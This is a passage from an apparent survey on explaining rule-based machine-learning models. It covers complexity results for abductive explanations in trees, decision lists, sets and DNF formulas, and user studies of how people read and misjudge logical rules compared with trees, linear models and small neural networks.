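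Neural networks' predictions are hard to explain because a network can reproduce any Boolean formula, gate by gate, so an algorithm that explained all networks would have to explain all formulas too. With some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also showed that deep networks can be harder to explain than shallow ones. For example, finding the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

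Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability, and they note that it covers only worst cases and single predictions. Another limitation is that it measures speed relative to the size of the model. One linear unit with 21 equal weights can represent a majority vote among 21 people. A decision tree for the same rule needs at least 352,716 endpoints for "yes" alone, one for each possible group of 11 supporters. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the tree counts as fast by the definition, even though it has to process a very large tree.

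The ranking also leaves out decision lists and decision sets, the formats that people usually have in mind when they talk about rules.

### Tree paths contain surplus conditions

The discarding procedure is fast for a tree. A program can check whether a set of features is sufficient by following every branch that those features leave open and seeing whether all the endpoints have the same class. However, the path that an input follows through the tree may itself be a poor explanation.

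A decision tree could test for 20 danger signs in turn and mark a patient as urgent at the first "yes". A patient who has only the twentieth sign follows a path with 20 conditions, 19 of them negative, but the abductive explanation is just "sign 20". Rearranging the tree doesn't help, because any tree for this task has to test for all 20 signs before it can classify a patient as not urgent, and a "yes" on the last test always ends a 20-condition path. The same policy as a DNF formula is "sign 1 OR sign 2 OR ... OR sign 20", and the only clause that is true for this patient, "sign 20", is the explanation.

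Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation, even in the smallest possible tree for a function. They also found surplus conditions in almost every kind of tree they examined, including trees from several learning algorithms, provably optimal sparse trees, and trees printed in textbooks. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* analyses an optimal tree with five features in which six of the eight paths have surplus conditions. One of these paths tests all five features although two would suffice.

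*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* argues that surplus conditions matter even in a small tree, because if they were acceptable, listing every feature would be an acceptable explanation too. That isn't convincing, since one surplus condition out of three is a much smaller burden than 19 out of 20. A better argument is that a doctor who reads a long path may concentrate on symptoms that made no difference, and that a program can remove the surplus in negligible time. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means succinct explanations. But their own algorithms make tree explanations succinct, so their results support printing the reduced path.

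### Lists and sets can be as hard as neural networks

Decision lists have no such quick fix. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an abductive explanation for every decision list unless P = NP. A small puzzle shows why. Find values for a, b and c that meet all three of these requirements:

- a OR b
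- NOT a OR c
- NOT b OR NOT c

Now write a decision list with one rule for each way to violate a requirement:

1. IF NOT a AND NOT b THEN 0
2. ELSE IF a AND NOT c THEN 0
3. ELSE IF b AND c THEN 0
4. ELSE 1

The list predicts 1 for exactly the solutions of the puzzle, for example a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. If the puzzle had no solution, the list would always predict 0, and the abductive explanation for any prediction would be the empty set, because no change to the features could change the prediction. So anyone who could quickly explain a 0 could quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Solving such puzzles, with any number of features and requirements, is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. It is easy to tell whether a tree ever predicts 1 by looking for an endpoint marked 1.

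This argument doesn't depend on the order of the rules, because rules 1 to 3 all predict 0. It therefore also applies to DNF formulas and decision sets. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding the shortest explanation is Σ₂-hard for DNF formulas. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is also NP-hard for decision lists and sets.

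Together, these results put DNF formulas in the same complexity classes as neural networks for the first three questions in the table. The ranking by Barceló and colleagues supports the claim that trees are easier to explain than networks, but not that rules in general are.

Explaining predictions is much easier in practice than in the worst case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 decision lists from 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. They translated the explanation problem into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Running on a laptop with a limit of 30 minutes per list, the solver found every abductive explanation for every case with all 360 lists. Real lists evidently don't contain the sort of puzzle that makes the worst case hard.

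In the same experiment, the average abductive explanation had between 1 and 15.8 features, depending on the dataset. A *contrastive explanation*, which is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change to alter the prediction, averaged at most 2.8 features. For some of these lists, it is therefore far easier to tell people what would have changed the decision than to give a complete reason for it.

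### Conditions that make explanation easy again

Ordyniak and colleagues asked which features of a model cause the difficulty. Their tool is *parameterised complexity*, which measures how running time depends on a chosen quantity, such as the number of rules, separately from the overall size of the model. Bassan and colleagues did the same for ensembles, which are collections of models that vote. For the task of finding an abductive explanation, the main results are:

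| Model | Still hard if | Easy if |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | never hard | always |
| Decision list or set | every rule is short | there are few rules |
| Voting trees | every tree is tiny | there are few trees |
| Voting linear units | there are only two | (no such limit on their number) |

For lists and sets, explanation remains tractable if the number of rules is small, however many features there are and however long the rules get. Keeping the rules short doesn't help by itself, because the puzzles above remain NP-hard even if no requirement involves more than three features. This goes against the common advice to shorten rules, though that advice concerns human readers, not algorithms.

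Short rules do make it easier to find the smallest change to an input's features that would change the prediction. Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm that finds it in time proportional to a^k times the square of the model's size, where a is the number of literals in the longest rule and k is the number of features that have to change. With at most three literals per rule and two features to change, a^k is at most 9.

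A program can quickly explain a prediction made by a few voting trees because it can merge them into one tree. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every endpoint of the first, then attaches the third in the same way, and gives each endpoint of the merged tree the class that most of the original trees voted for. Three trees with ten endpoints each become one tree with at most 1,000 endpoints, which is still quick to explain, but a hundred such trees could give 10¹⁰⁰ endpoints. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. A Tsetlin machine, with its many voting clauses, resembles the case of many shallow trees. Merging does little to help a human reader, though, because a tree with 1,000 endpoints is no easier to understand than three small ones.

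A single linear unit is the easiest model to explain, but when two of them vote, even checking whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction becomes NP-hard.

### When a rule is its own explanation

Siala and colleagues looked for conditions under which nobody has to compute anything, because the rule that applied is already a correct reason. They consider decision sets whose literals have the form "feature = value", which includes all yes/no literals, and prove two results:

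- If a rule applies to an input and has no negative overlap with any other rule, its features are sufficient for the prediction.
- If, in addition, the set has no negative overlap anywhere and the rule has no redundant literals, its features are an abductive explanation.

A literal can be redundant in two ways. It is *locally* redundant if the rest of the rule already implies it, as "age over 30" is in a rule that also requires "age over 50". It is *globally* redundant if other rules for the same class cover all the cases that the literal excludes, like "NOT past default" on the longer path to refusal in the lender's tree. (The check has to take the default rule into account too. In the set "IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1; IF NOT x1 THEN 0; otherwise 1", x1 alone guarantees a 1.)

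For yes/no features with no known constraints among them, a person can check two rules for negative overlap by eye. Both rules can apply to the same input unless one contains a literal and the other contains its negation. "Employed AND NOT high debt" and "NOT employed AND high debt" can't both apply, but "employed AND NOT high debt" and "past default" can. Two rules that share no features always overlap, so short rules are especially likely to overlap. Shortening rules makes them easier to read but less likely to be correct reasons.

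Siala and colleagues then tested whether common software produces rules that meet their conditions. They learned models from public datasets with four tools: Orange, which learns decision sets; Boomer, which learns rules whose scores are added together; scikit-learn, which grows trees greedily; and Interpretable AI, which learns optimal trees. They checked for overlap and redundancy with a SAT solver, using constraints such as "a length of 17 is not over 30" to exclude impossible inputs.

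About 50% of the pairs of rules that predict different classes had negative overlap in Orange's decision sets, and 99% did in Boomer's. Siala and colleagues point out that the Boomer figure is unsurprising, because the method relies on many rules applying at once and correcting one another. Boomer's rules shouldn't be read one at a time, but they weren't designed to be. The figure for Orange is more damaging, because Orange produces the kind of IF–THEN rules that people do read one at a time. Its sets averaged 175 rules with two or three literals each, so frequent overlap is to be expected. A pair counts as overlapping if both rules apply to at least one possible input, so the 50% isn't the share of real cases that run into a conflict, which the study doesn't report.

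Trees can't have negative overlap, because every input follows exactly one path, but many had redundant literals. At least 175 of the 196 classification trees from scikit-learn contained a globally redundant literal, and about a third of all literals in those trees were globally redundant. Of the 177 optimal trees, 135 contained one, and about 10% of the literals in those trees were globally redundant. Orange and Boomer had hardly any redundant literals. So a tree path gives a correct reason with surplus conditions, while a rule from a decision set has few surplus conditions but may not be a correct reason.

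For comparison, Siala and colleagues ran the same test on Anchors, a post hoc method that explains the predictions of any model with rules that are supposed to be sufficient. They used three datasets and four types of model. Rules for different classes overlapped in every case, but in only 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs. For neural networks the range was 0.5% to 3.6%. This doesn't make rules extracted from a network more trustworthy than Orange's rules. Some of them had up to 17 conditions, and long rules rarely overlap. They can also be wrong without overlapping. In tests on boosted trees that *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* reports, the share of Anchors rules that failed to guarantee the prediction ranged from 3% on one lending dataset to 99.7% on a German credit dataset. (Those tests treated every combination of feature values as possible, which makes the method look somewhat worse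 than it is.)

### Formulas with guaranteed short explanations

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) ask in *Interpretable DNFs* which models have a short explanation for *every* prediction. They treat how hard it is to find that explanation as a separate question.

They call a classifier interpretable for a given number k if each prediction has an abductive explanation with at most k features. They prove that a yes/no classifier has this property exactly when two DNF formulas exist, one for each class, and no clause in either has more than k literals. The loan policy qualifies with k = 2:

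> Deny if (past default) OR (NOT employed AND high debt).
>
> Approve if (NOT past default AND employed) OR (NOT past default AND NOT high debt).

The formula for approvals gives the lender a clause to show a successful applicant, which a formula for refusals alone does not.

A classifier with short clauses for one class can still need long explanations for the other. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of 100 two-literal clauses, none of which share any features. Two features are enough to explain any refusal. Explaining an approval means ruling out all 100 clauses, which takes 100 features, one from each clause. Cooper and colleagues note that decision lists, linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks can all need explanations whose length grows in proportion to the number of features. Among common models, only trees with a small fixed depth avoid this.

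Their main theorem is that if every prediction has an explanation with at most k features, the classifier can be written as a DNF formula with at most k^k clauses, no matter how many features the data contain. That is 4 clauses for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 256 for k = 4. So if individual predictions have short explanations, the whole model can also be written as a small formula, which links local and global interpretability.

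This link soon becomes too weak to be useful as k grows. For k = 7, roughly the number of things that Rudin thinks people can handle at once, the bound is 823,543 clauses. A formula can reach the bound, as one with three clauses of three literals each and no shared features does for k = 3. An input makes that formula false only if it violates a literal in each clause. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose those literals, and the formula for the other class needs a clause for each.

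Cooper and colleagues also propose a new type of formula that meets their condition by design, the *nested k-DNF*. It arranges literals in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each clause takes literals from the left end of one or more rows, without gaps and with at most k literals in total. With a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, a possible formula for class 1 is

> (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (c AND d)

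and the formula for class 0 is then

> (NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT a AND NOT d) OR (NOT b AND NOT c).

Every prediction has a reason with two features, although no tree of depth two can represent this classifier. In experiments, nested formulas were competitive with decision trees. They are one of the few proposals in this literature that directly address the length of explanations, since most of the work is on computing explanations for existing models.

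### A five-rule list

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as models get larger without limit, so it doesn't apply to a list with five rules. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left lists with a couple of rules and a few literals out of their experiments as uninteresting, but these are the lists Rudin recommends. Ordyniak and colleagues found that explanation is tractable when the number of rules is small.

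Even when the problem of explaining a prediction is in P, a person may not be able to solve it. A program can explain any prediction of a tree with 1,024 endpoints almost instantly, but a person working by hand would have to keep track of hundreds of branches. Complexity classes separate problems by what computers can do with large inputs, so they don't measure what a human reader can follow.

What does carry over to small lists is the gap between the rule that applied and the correct reason. Here is a shortened version of an example from *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*:

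1. IF x1 AND x3 THEN 1
2. ELSE IF x2 AND x4 AND x5 THEN 0
3. ELSE IF NOT x1 AND x3 THEN 1
4. ELSE IF x4 AND x5 THEN 0
5. ELSE 1

For the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1, x5 = 1, rule 2 applies and predicts 0. Its three literals don't guarantee a 0, because rule 1 would come first if x1 and x3 were both 1. A correct reason has to rule out every way of predicting 1. The value x3 = 0 blocks rules 1 and 3. With x4 = 1 and x5 = 1, rule 4 applies whenever rule 2 doesn't, so no input with these values reaches rule 5. The shortest abductive explanation is therefore {x3, x4, x5}. The only other one is {x1, x2, x4, x5}, because x1 = 0 blocks rule 1 and rule 2 then applies whatever x3 is. Each explanation contains a feature that rule 2 doesn't mention, and the shorter one leaves out x2, which rule 2 does mention.

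A careful reader can work this out in a minute and check the answer against all 32 possible inputs, but someone reading quickly will probably quote rule 2 and be wrong. This example is deliberately awkward, but the three-rule list at the start of this section can mislead readers in the same way.

With so few rules, it is also possible to remove the trap by rewriting the model. The five-rule list is equivalent to this decision set:

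- IF NOT x3 AND x4 AND x5 THEN 0
- IF NOT x1 AND x2 AND x4 AND x5 THEN 0
- If no rule applies, 1

Both rules predict the same class, so they have no negative overlap, and neither contains a redundant literal. When the model is written this way, whichever rule applies is itself an abductive explanation of the prediction. Predictions of 1 also have short explanations: "NOT x4", "NOT x5", "x1 AND x3" or "NOT x2 AND x3".

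## Experiments on how people read logical rules

The five-rule list and the decision set that replaced it make the same predictions. A proof can show which of them gives correct reasons, but it takes experiments to find out which one people read faster or with fewer mistakes. Psychologists studying how people learn concepts ran the earliest relevant experiments.

### Simple concepts have short formulas

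In the 1960s, psychologists studied why people find some yes/no concepts easier to learn than others. Most compared "A AND B" with "A OR B" and found that people learn the first more quickly. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* still treats this result as well known. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested a much wider range of 41 concept types, each with three or four features.

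Feldman showed 215 people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, every possible amoeba appeared for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of an invented species on one half of the screen and the rest on the other. Participants then saw the same amoebas one at a time and pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species.

Feldman measures a concept by its *Boolean complexity*, the number of literals in the shortest formula that expresses it. "(A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)" contains four literals but means the same as "A", so its complexity is 1. Exclusive or can't be shortened this way, so its complexity is 4. The loan policy has complexity 3. If approval counts as positive, the policy has the same structure as the simplest of the study's concepts with three features and three positive cases.

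Participants made more mistakes as complexity increased, and fewer when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples". Together, these two effects explained about half of the variation in the scores. The second effect could explain why AND is easier than OR. Of the four combinations of values, "A AND B" is true for one and "A OR B" is true for three. Both rules separate one combination from the rest, so they are equally complex, but only with AND is the smaller group the positive one.

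The match between complexity and difficulty is less exact than Feldman believed. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied the six types of concept with three features and four positive cases, in work that Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) rank with Feldman's as the high point of this line of research. People found one type easiest, exclusive or next, then three types about equally hard, and one type hardest. Feldman calculated complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which fit this order perfectly. But finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable, so Feldman used rules of thumb, and they missed some shorter formulas. One of the three middle types appears as

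> (NOT a AND NOT (b AND c)) OR (a AND NOT b AND c)

with six literals, although four are enough:

> (NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c)

Another of the three needs only five. After these corrections, people find one concept harder than exclusive-or although the two have the same complexity, and the three types that people find equally hard differ in complexity. The fit is therefore no longer perfect, though the overall trend may well remain.

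In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the study, Chater (2000) asked how far the result would extend beyond yes/no concepts. That matters less here, because rule-based classifiers consist of yes/no concepts. A bigger limitation is that Feldman's participants had to find the pattern in a set of examples and never saw a formula. The reader of a classifier gets the formula the learning algorithm produced, which may be much longer than necessary. About a third of the literals were redundant in the scikit-learn trees that Siala and colleagues examined. The printed model might therefore be tedious to read even if the underlying concept is easy to learn.

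### Tables, trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave 51 business students finished models for making credit decisions. The models were decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules or *oblique rules*, whose conditions use weighted sums, such as "income minus twice the debt is over 10". The students, who had never used any of these formats, had to classify an applicant, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent.

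They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and they also voted tables the easiest to use. As a decision table, the loan policy looks like this:

| Past default | Employed | High debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | deny |
| no | yes | any | approve |
| no | no | yes | deny |
| no | no | no | approve |

Exactly one row applies to each applicant, as in the tables Huysmans and colleagues used, so the reader doesn't have to consider row order or conflicts between rows. The rows are the four paths of a tree that checks for past default, then for a job, then for high debt. If people do better with the table than with the tree, the presentation must be the reason, because the logic is the same.

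The columns are probably part of the reason. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) changed only the layout of the rules. They showed 18 rules about eight features to 338 people recruited online. Each rule had at most three conditions. The rules came from diabetes data, but participants in a pilot study had guessed the answers from what they knew about age and weight, so Yuan and colleagues renamed the features after minerals such as calcium and magnesium.

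One group saw the rules as ordinary lines of text. The other three groups saw each feature in its own column, with the conditions shown as text, coloured graphics or both. Some questions asked for the most common prediction among the rules that fit a given person. People needed over 40 seconds per question with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with any of the three column layouts. Other questions gave a prediction and asked for the most common value of a feature. On these, people were 7 seconds faster with text in columns and 11 seconds faster with graphics in columns than with ordinary text. Accuracy was high and nearly the same for every layout.

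Presenting a small rule set as a table can therefore make it much quicker to use without changing the model. However, the table needs a column for every feature that any rule mentions, so it fits on a screen with eight features but not with the hundreds of pixels in an image of a digit.

Studies differ on whether decision trees or rules are easier to understand. When Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, the students judged trees more understandable than rules. That study recorded only opinions, whereas Huysmans and colleagues also measured performance.

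A tree's shape may matter less than how much of it the reader needs. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 data-mining novices and experts 98 questions about trees with up to 11 endpoints. They varied the number of endpoints, the number of branches at each step and the *question depth*, meaning how far down the tree someone must read to answer. Question depth had the most effect on difficulty. This supports the earlier point that a clerk can easily use a large tree if its paths are short, although 11 endpoints is far fewer than 1,024.

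### Decision sets and decision lists

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared decision sets with decision lists. They asked people to describe in words which cases a model assigns to a class, and had judges grade the descriptions. Participants also answered multiple-choice questions about the model's predictions for particular cases, some of which left out information that the model needed. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that participants described the boundaries of decision sets faster and more accurately than those of decision lists.

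One likely reason is that a rule in a decision list covers only the cases that earlier rules didn't match, so a reader describing it must also state that none of those rules applied. In a decision set, the reader can start from each rule as it stands.

Describing a decision set one rule at a time only works if the rules rarely conflict. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their learning algorithm with this in mind, so it penalises the number of rules, their length and the overlap between them. The result therefore supports decision sets that are kept small, with little overlap. It is weaker evidence for large sets with many overlaps, like those Siala and colleagues learned with Orange. People who describe such a set this way will be quick, but their descriptions will often be wrong.

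### Is DNF easier to read than other formulas?

Many researchers who build rule-based classifiers assume that DNF is the natural form for readers. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested this assumption with 25 people at MIT in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*.

Booth and colleagues wrote programs that drove a car on a highway, sorted casualties by urgency or played a hand game called chopsticks. Each program came with an explanation of when it would take a certain action. For example, a car might merge left when there was a vehicle in front of it and none to its left. They translated the explanations into eight logical forms, some flat like disjunctive normal form (DNF) and some with several layers of nesting, and displayed them as indented English lists. Participants read a scenario and an explanation, then decided whether the program would take the action.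 The researchers made some of the programs behave badly so that participants couldn't rely on common sense about driving to answer.

Each participant answered 60 questions. On average, they were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds per question. DNF had no detectable effect on accuracy, time or confidence. Formula size affected time and confidence but not accuracy, and the topic affected all three. Most participants said the hand game was the hardest topic, and some of them blamed the arithmetic it required.

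The experiment had only 25 participants and accuracy was above 90%, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for DNF. When Booth and colleagues showed participants examples of four of the forms afterwards, most picked either DNF or ORs joined by AND as the easiest. Several said that DNF let them stop reading early, since one true clause makes the whole formula true. But they described a formula with four layers of nesting as tedious rather than difficult.

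The forms also differ in how many kinds of question a computer can answer about them quickly, but this difference had no clear effect on people. This is direct evidence that the complexity results should be kept separate from claims about human readers.

### Trouble with NOT

Negation made more difference than the choice of form. Participants were slightly less accurate on formulas that applied NOT to a whole group of conditions, as in "none of the following" (p = 0.046). The interviews gave stronger evidence, with 23 of the 25 participants calling "none of" particularly hard and ten complaining about double negatives. One explained that people usually look for true statements, so "none of" forces them to reverse their thinking.

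In experiments with everyday sentences, by contrast, people interpret "it's not the case that A or B" more accurately than "it's not the case that both A and B". This makes sense because the first leaves one possibility (neither is true) and the second leaves three. Yet only one participant in the study by Booth and colleagues singled out "not both" as hard. The tasks may explain the difference. Interpreting a denial means working out what could be true, whereas Booth's participants already knew the facts and had to check them against a list.

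In DNF and in the clauses of a Tsetlin machine, NOT can apply to single features but not to groups of them. Baron, in a doctoral thesis on how programmers read logical expressions in code, found that double negations are especially troublesome and that people take longer over a false literal than over a true one. Expressions are easier if all of their variables are negated or none are. By that standard, "NOT employed AND high debt" is slightly awkward, and "unemployed AND high debt" would be better. A feature name that already contains a negation, such as "no past default", is worse, because the learning algorithm will sooner or later produce "NOT no past default".

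Software could fix much of this by giving every feature two positive names, one for each value. Someone would have to think of the names, though this would be easy for the lender's three features.

### What makes a decision set slow to use

Lage and colleagues ran the most careful test of which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote small decision sets by hand and varied three things:

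- **Size.** The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- **Intermediate concepts.** The set used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions as building blocks. Either each block had a name and a definition on its own line, or its conditions were written out wherever it was used.
- **Repetition.** The features of the case at hand appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set.

The decision sets described the needs of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about people. The rules matched symptoms to drugs in one version and situations such as "weekend" to foods in the other. Participants did three tasks. In *simulation*, they worked out what the model would recommend. In *verification*, they checked a given recommendation. In the *counterfactual* task, they said whether changing one feature would make a right recommendation wrong, or a wrong one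 right.

Lage and colleagues told participants to be accurate first and fast second, and timed only the correct answers. These are the estimated effects on the time per question:

| Change to the decision set | Drug version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in the outputs | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
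| One more repetition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Intermediate concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, size in only one, and repetition in neither. Each additional concept added as much time as five or six additional lines. Over the range tested, going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds.

Lage and colleagues found that participants were faster without named concepts, even though the lines were longer. They had expected names to help, because a reader can remember one name instead of several conditions. They suggest that the definitions made the set of rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. For example, a lender could define "vulnerable" as "NOT employed AND high debt" and refuse anyone who is vulnerable, which shortens the refusal rule but requires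 a new reader to look up the definition.

The result may not hold for familiar terms, because a loan officer who used "vulnerable" every day would already know what it meant. In an earlier experiment that Lage and colleagues mention, recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. The new Tsetlin machines by Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues are unlikely to have this advantage, because their clauses refer to what other clauses matched, and nobody has given those matches familiar names.

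The algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues reduces the overlap between rules, which also reduces repetition, but repetition had only a small effect on readers. Lage and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about length and new concepts, which seems right for reading speed. But overlap also determines whether a rule is a correct reason for a prediction, as Siala and colleagues proved, and a timing experiment can't detect incorrect reasons.

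None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants slowed down to avoid mistakes. The type of question did have a significant effect. In the experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were about 80% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, and counterfactual answers took 14 to 21 seconds longer. A rejected applicant who asks "would I have got the loan if I'd had a job?" is asking a counterfactual question. It is usually easy for a computer to find the smallest change that alters a prediction, so the lender should have a computer do this rather than leave the applicant to work it out from the rules.

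The results come from a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and gave them a tutorial and up to two sets of three practice questions. They kept only those who answered all three questions in one set correctly, then dropped six more who had probably been distracted, which left 367. Well over half of the recruits had therefore failed to show that they could use a small decision set, although most people in the sample had a bachelor's degree.

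These results count against, but don't refute, the argument that people are naturally good at reading short AND-rules. *Drop Clause* relies on that argument. The experiments used a harder format than a plain IF–THEN rule, with outputs that had several terms and a dictionary of drugs or foods to consult. People who do online tasks for a fixed fee also have a reason to hurry.

### Rules that people follow but misjudge

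People can apply a rule correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. For a doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, Kliegr collected nearly 3,000 judgments to test whether well-known reasoning errors affect how people understand learned rules.

One of the experiments repeated the "Linda problem" with online participants. In the original, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination, and many of them rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One possible explanation is that people misread "and". In ordinary English, "we refuse applicants with past defaults and applicants with high debt" means that either problem is enough for refusal. A reader who takes the AND in a rule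 this way will think the rule covers many more cases than it does. Kliegr found some evidence for this misreading, but describes it as limited.

The evidence that people neglect sample size is stronger. Rule-learning software often prints two numbers beside a rule: its *confidence*, the share of matching cases for which it was right, and its *support*, which reflects how many cases it matched. Suppose one rule was right for 19 of 20 applicants and another for 1,800 of 2,000. The first has the higher confidence, 95% against 90%. But a rule that is right only 85% of the time in the long run would get at least 19 out of 20 about one time in six, so the first figure says little. In a later experiment by Kliegr and co-workers, people who saw both numbers almost disregarded the support. (RIPPER's pruning measure has the same weakness, since it depends only on the share of correct cases.)

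The same line of research tested whether people find short rules more plausible. Participants saw pairs of rules learned from real data and said which one they found more convincing. They showed no strong preference for the shorter rule, and in some domains they slightly preferred the longer one. Extra conditions may make a rule sound better informed, just as adding "feminist" makes the description of Linda sound more fitting.

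People can be quicker with one rule and more convinced by another, so this is consistent with the timing experiments. But it is a problem for anyone who measures interpretability by how much readers like a rule. Izza and colleagues treat surplus conditions as a defect, but readers may like them. A developer who chose rules by asking people which ones they found convincing could end up with a model that is slower to use and no more accurate. Kliegr nevertheless recommends concise models, arguing that they reduce the effect of many of the biases.

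### Beyond eighteen rules

Lage and colleagues tested decision sets with at most 10 lines, Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 endpoints, and Yuan and colleagues used 18 rules. At these sizes, people who understand the format can usually find the right answer in under a minute. This is good evidence for simulatability in Lipton's sense, and it covers the kind of model Rudin recommends.

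In the benchmark settings by Thambawita and colleagues, a Tsetlin machine for handwritten digits uses 2,000 clauses for each of the ten digits. If each clause added about a second, as each line did in the experiment by Lage and colleagues, a person would need more than half an hour to check the clauses for one digit and about six hours to classify a single image. The actual time could be shorter, because a reader can stop checking a clause at its first false literal, or longer, because these clauses can be much longer than the lines in the experiment. The reader would also need time to add up the votes, which no participant in these studies had to do.

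An expert might read through the clauses of such a machine and notice an error, though nobody would use it by hand. One such error would be a rule that treats asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia. Lage and colleagues mention a real model that learned this pattern because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. They leave to future work whether people who are good at simulating a model are also good at finding such errors. Their own tasks didn't require the outside knowledge that a reader would need to recognize the asthma rule as wrong.

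People may also become unwilling to read a formula well before it reaches thousands of clauses. Booth and colleagues planned to test ten logical forms but dropped two because the formulas were so long that people in the pilot studies refused to engage with them.

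## Experiments comparing people's use of rules and of other models

The experiments described so far compared rules with other rules, or with trees and tables that express the same logic. Testing whether people understand rules better than neural networks requires giving people both.

### Trees, linear models and small networks

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people decision trees, logistic regression models and neural networks. *Logistic regression* is a linear model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and turns the total into a probability. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best to answer correctly.

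Each person worked with one model of each type, in random order. The models were built from artificial datasets with two, three or five numeric features, labelled only a, b, c and so on, so that participants could not use background knowledge. The networks were tiny. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three units, but its sample worksheet shows two such layers, which require 18 multiplications for an input with two features and 27 for one with five.

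Participants first worked out whether the model's output for a given input was yes or no. Then they said what the output would be if one feature had a slightly different value. They followed a diagram for the tree and filled in a worksheet for the other models, which took them through the arithmetic, with one page per layer for the network. On the second question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy on either question.

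| Correct answers (of 930) | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a given input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues used exact binomial tests to compare the scores on each question with guessing, and one-sided Fisher exact tests to compare the models with each other. They multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they considered. People did better than chance on everything except the "what if" question about networks (p = 0.78). They did better with trees than with logistic regression or networks on all three measures (every p < 0.00000001). They did better with logistic regression than with networks on the "what if" question (p = 0.003) and on getting both questions right (p = 0.0006), but not on working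 out the output. Fisher's test assumes that different people used each model, which wasn't the case here, but the gap between trees and networks is too wide for that to matter.

### Diagrams against worksheets

The networks were small, which made the comparison more favorable to them than a realistic one would be, yet even these networks took some people more than half an hour. The trees did better even though the data probably put them at a disadvantage. The researchers had rotated three of the four datasets, so the boundary between the classes presumably ran diagonally to the features, which forces a tree to make extra comparisons.

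The format, on the other hand, favoured trees. Following a tree diagram takes a few comparisons, while completing a network's worksheet takes a page of decimal arithmetic in which one slip can ruin the answer. For a tree, the "what if" question repeated the first task with a new number, and people scored almost the same on both. For a network, they had to redo the sums without blanks to write in, or guess from the old sums. A spreadsheet would remove most of this difficulty without making the network any easier to understand. Even people who correctly worked out a network's output probably had no idea what its units had learned, so the worksheets measured little besides simulatability.

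The experiment also didn't separate the effect of model type from that of model size. People became less accurate with trees as the number of operations grew, and they consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. Slack and colleagues didn't test trees that needed as many, partly because the diagrams would have been too big to display, and they acknowledge that the number of operations could explain the failures instead of the type of model. They showed that people can trace a small tree more reliably than they can do a small network's arithmetic. Since each path of a tree is a rule, this counts in favour of small rule-based models in which exactly one rule applies.

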